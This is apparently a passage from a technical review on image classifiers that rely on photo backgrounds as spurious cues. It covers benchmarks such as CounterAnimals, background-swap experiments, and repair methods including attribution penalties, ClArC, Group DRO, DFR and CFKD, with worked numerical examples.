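Agarwal and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy doesn't prove reliance on the background. They re-examined CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set with less typical backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they attributed only 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set to the background. Those errors make up about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so the background explains less than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point difference. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals,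 such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The two sets also differed in the animals' poses.

To decide which errors came from the background, they blocked CLIP's access to groups of similar patches, measured how much the match with the predicted label fell, and checked whether the important patches lay on the object. Their method did well on deletion and insertion tests, but sorting the errors this way still depends on a heatmap. The figures also cover only errors, so they leave out a bird that CLIP identifies correctly from the water around it, even though the same reliance on the background will cause a mistake when the bird is on dry land.

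On the new backgrounds, the share of errors attributed to the background rose to between 14% and 36%, depending on the model, and to between 28% and 51% when the objects were also smaller. A developer whose cameras are far from their subjects should therefore test with small objects as well as the large, central ones typical of ImageNet.

Diffusion classifiers seem to depend on the background more. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a caption. To use one as a classifier, researchers add noise to a photograph, try each class name as the caption, and choose the name with which the model predicts the noise most accurately. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared such a classifier with a version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder, on 20 ImageNet classes.

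| Background | Diffusion classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Regenerated from a caption of the photograph | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

With the conflicting backgrounds, the diffusion classifier lost 14.7 and 19.1 points and CLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4, although the paper's text gives CLIP's loss as about 2. When the background was removed, the diffusion classifier lost 10 points and CLIP lost almost nothing. A background made to suit the class name improved both models' scores, but the diffusion classifier's rose more.

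Fathi and colleagues explain this by noting that the classifier sums its error over every pixel, so a large background contributes more than a small object. Their heatmaps show most of the error in the background. This explanation is incomplete, because the classifier compares totals between captions. If the background contributes an error of 100 under both "cow" and "camel", and the animal contributes 10 and 14, the totals are 110 and 114. The background makes up most of each total but has no effect on the choice. It matters only when its error changes with the caption, and a heatmap for one caption can't show that, so the accuracies are better evidence here than the heatmaps.

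### When using the background is legitimate

Some reliance on the background is sensible. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use context, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. But this reliance is a fault when the association between object and background may not hold where the model is used.

Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the training photographs, and 95% of the cows but only 5% of the camels stand on grass. Grass then multiplies the odds in favour of a cow by 19. Suppose also that a blurred animal on grass has a shape that is four times as likely for a camel as for a cow. In a region with the same proportions as the training photographs, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of a cow, an 83% chance, so "cow" is the best answer. On a farm where the camels graze on grass as well, the grass carries no information, and "camel" is right 80% of the time.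 Whether the same classifier is right to use the grass in the same photograph therefore depends on where the photograph was taken.

The criterion is therefore whether the association between the background and the label will hold wherever people use the model. A developer can check this by training a network on backgrounds alone and testing it on photographs from where the model will be used. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone classified 42% to 49% of the original photographs correctly. If such a network did no better than guessing at a new site, the association would not hold there. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues cite work by Beery and others in which classifiers for wildlife cameras relied so heavily on the scenery that they failed at new sites.

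An association that holds on average may still be a poor cue if the exceptions matter most. Jaguars often appear in the same places, so the background helps to identify them. But conservationists use these networks to track the animals' movements, and a network that relies on the background is most likely to fail when a jaguar goes somewhere new.

A stable association can also be unsuitable for the prediction's purpose. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network that detected pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays, which worked because some hospitals had more cases than others. The markers might keep predicting pneumonia at those hospitals for years, but a doctor already knows where she works and wants a prediction based on the patient's lungs. If she combines the network's prediction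 with what she knows about how common pneumonia is at her hospital, she will count the same information twice.

### Changing the backgrounds in training

If the reliance is a fault, the most direct repair is to break the association in the training data. New photographs of cows on beaches and roads would do this without any editing, but they take time to collect. Swapping the backgrounds in existing photographs is cheaper. Xiao and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks on three versions of their data:

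| Training images | Original photographs | Same-class swaps | Random swaps | Background only (tiled box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Random swaps | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |
| Next-class swaps | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 8.2% |

Randomly swapping backgrounds reduced the gap from 20.2 points to almost zero and left the network barely better than chance when given only the background. However, accuracy on the original photographs fell by 12.7 points. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the network no longer uses backgrounds that did help on those photographs. Crude cut-outs may account for some of the rest. A developer could mix swapped and original images to recover some accuracy, but that would also preserve some of the association.

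The last row shows why the new backgrounds have to be random. In those training images, the background always came from the next class on the list, so it still predicted the label perfectly. The network learned this new rule and scored 78% on test images that followed it. It scored below chance on backgrounds alone because it had learned to associate each one with a different class from the one it came from. Moving every cow from grass to sand would likewise replace one shortcut with another.

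### Penalising attribution outside the object

Attribution can be part of the repair as well as the search. In 2017 Ross and others introduced a training method called "Right for the Right Reasons", which penalises a network for attribution scores in places that a person has marked as irrelevant. In a simple form, training minimises

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_{p\,\notin\,\text{object}} a_p^2$$

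where $a_p$ is the score of pixel $p$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two background pixels have scores of 3 and −1, the sum is 10, and training can reduce it by making the prediction less sensitive to them. The method needs a mask for each training image but no new photographs.

The penalty can fail because it acts on the attribution scores, which can be small even when the network relies heavily on the background. If the scores are gradients, saturation can cause this. A network could keep the penalty low by becoming insensitive to small changes in the grass while still depending on whether grass is present.

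A mask also doesn't help with a cue that covers the object, such as a colour tint over the whole picture. Later methods therefore work on the network's internal features, comparing images with and without the cue to find the direction in which those features change. P-ClArC sets every image to the same position along that direction, so the later layers can't use it. RR-ClArC keeps the direction but penalises the network's sensitivity to it. P-ClArC can reduce accuracy if the direction also carries information about the object, which is more likely when there are few images.

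### Reweighting groups

Developers can also change how much each image counts in training, without altering the images. They first group the images by label and background. Suppose 950 cows are on grass and 50 on sand, while 950 camels are on sand and 50 on grass. A network that uses only the background classifies 95% of the images correctly, but it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong. If all four groups count equally, the same network scores only 50%, so a network must use something other than the background to do well in training.

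Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) takes this further by concentrating on whichever group the network currently does worst on:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \text{average loss on group } g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is quicker. It retrains only the trained network's last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work if the earlier layers already detect the animal and the last layer simply gives too much weight to the ground.

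Both methods need to know which group each image belongs to, and they depend on the rare groups. To balance the groups above, each cow on sand has to count 19 times as much as a cow on grass. With only 5 cows on sand out of 1,000, each would have to count 199 times as much, and a large network could memorise them.

### Comparing the repairs

Delzer and Bender tested several of these methods under the conditions that make them hardest to use: few images, an extremely strong spurious association, and validation data with the same bias as the training data.

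| Method | How it changes the network | Needs group or cue labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Trains it to do better on the worst group | Yes |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | Yes |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from its internal features | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Yes |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds counterfactual images to its training data | No |

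The last three methods, which are based on explanations, generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent. If making the ground sandier changes the prediction from cow to camel, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data, labelled as a cow, to train the network not to predict a camel from sand alone.

This ranking needs independent confirmation, because Bender is also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD. The comparison may also have put Group DRO at a disadvantage. Developers usually apply it from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender used it to correct networks that were already biased, so that all the methods started from the same point. They did not test the original penalty by Ross and others. They also note that earlier benchmarks of other repair methods had mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matched or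 outperformed the repairs.

Labelling every image by hand is often infeasible, so SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, was also tested as a way to find the groups. It had difficulty with complex features and with very rare groups, which the repairs need most.

Choosing the settings was unreliable for a similar reason. If the validation data contain only five cows on sand, one more correct answer raises the accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points. A developer who tries 30 settings and keeps the one with the highest score may just be picking one that scored well by chance. Adding a few dozen photographs from the rare groups to the validation data could help more than a better repair method.

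### Testing the repaired classifier

After a repair, the developer has to run the intervention test again, using objects and backgrounds that played no part in the repair. Suppose two repairs of the cow classifier give these results:

| Classifier | Original photographs | Same-class swaps | Random swaps | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 95% | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
| Repair A | 93% | 87% | 84% | 3 points |
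| Repair B | 76% | 71% | 70% | 1 point |

Repair B has the smaller gap, but its only effect was to make the classifier worse on familiar backgrounds. With Repair A, the classifier recognises many more cows on unfamiliar backgrounds. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to choose a repair, and accuracy on random swaps must also rise.

A cleaner heatmap can't replace this test. Xiao and colleagues show two photographs in which the heatmap falls more on the object for the network trained on random swaps than for the ordinary network. This agrees with the swap results, but two examples would be weak evidence without them. The watermark experiment found that heatmaps depended much more on whether a watermark was visible than on whether the network had learned to use it. If the repair penalized attribution outside the object, the network was trained to produce a clean heatmap, so the heatmap can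 be clean even if the network still uses the background.

The retest should also cover the other suspected cues, because a classifier that can no longer use the grass may have started to rely on the fence around the field.
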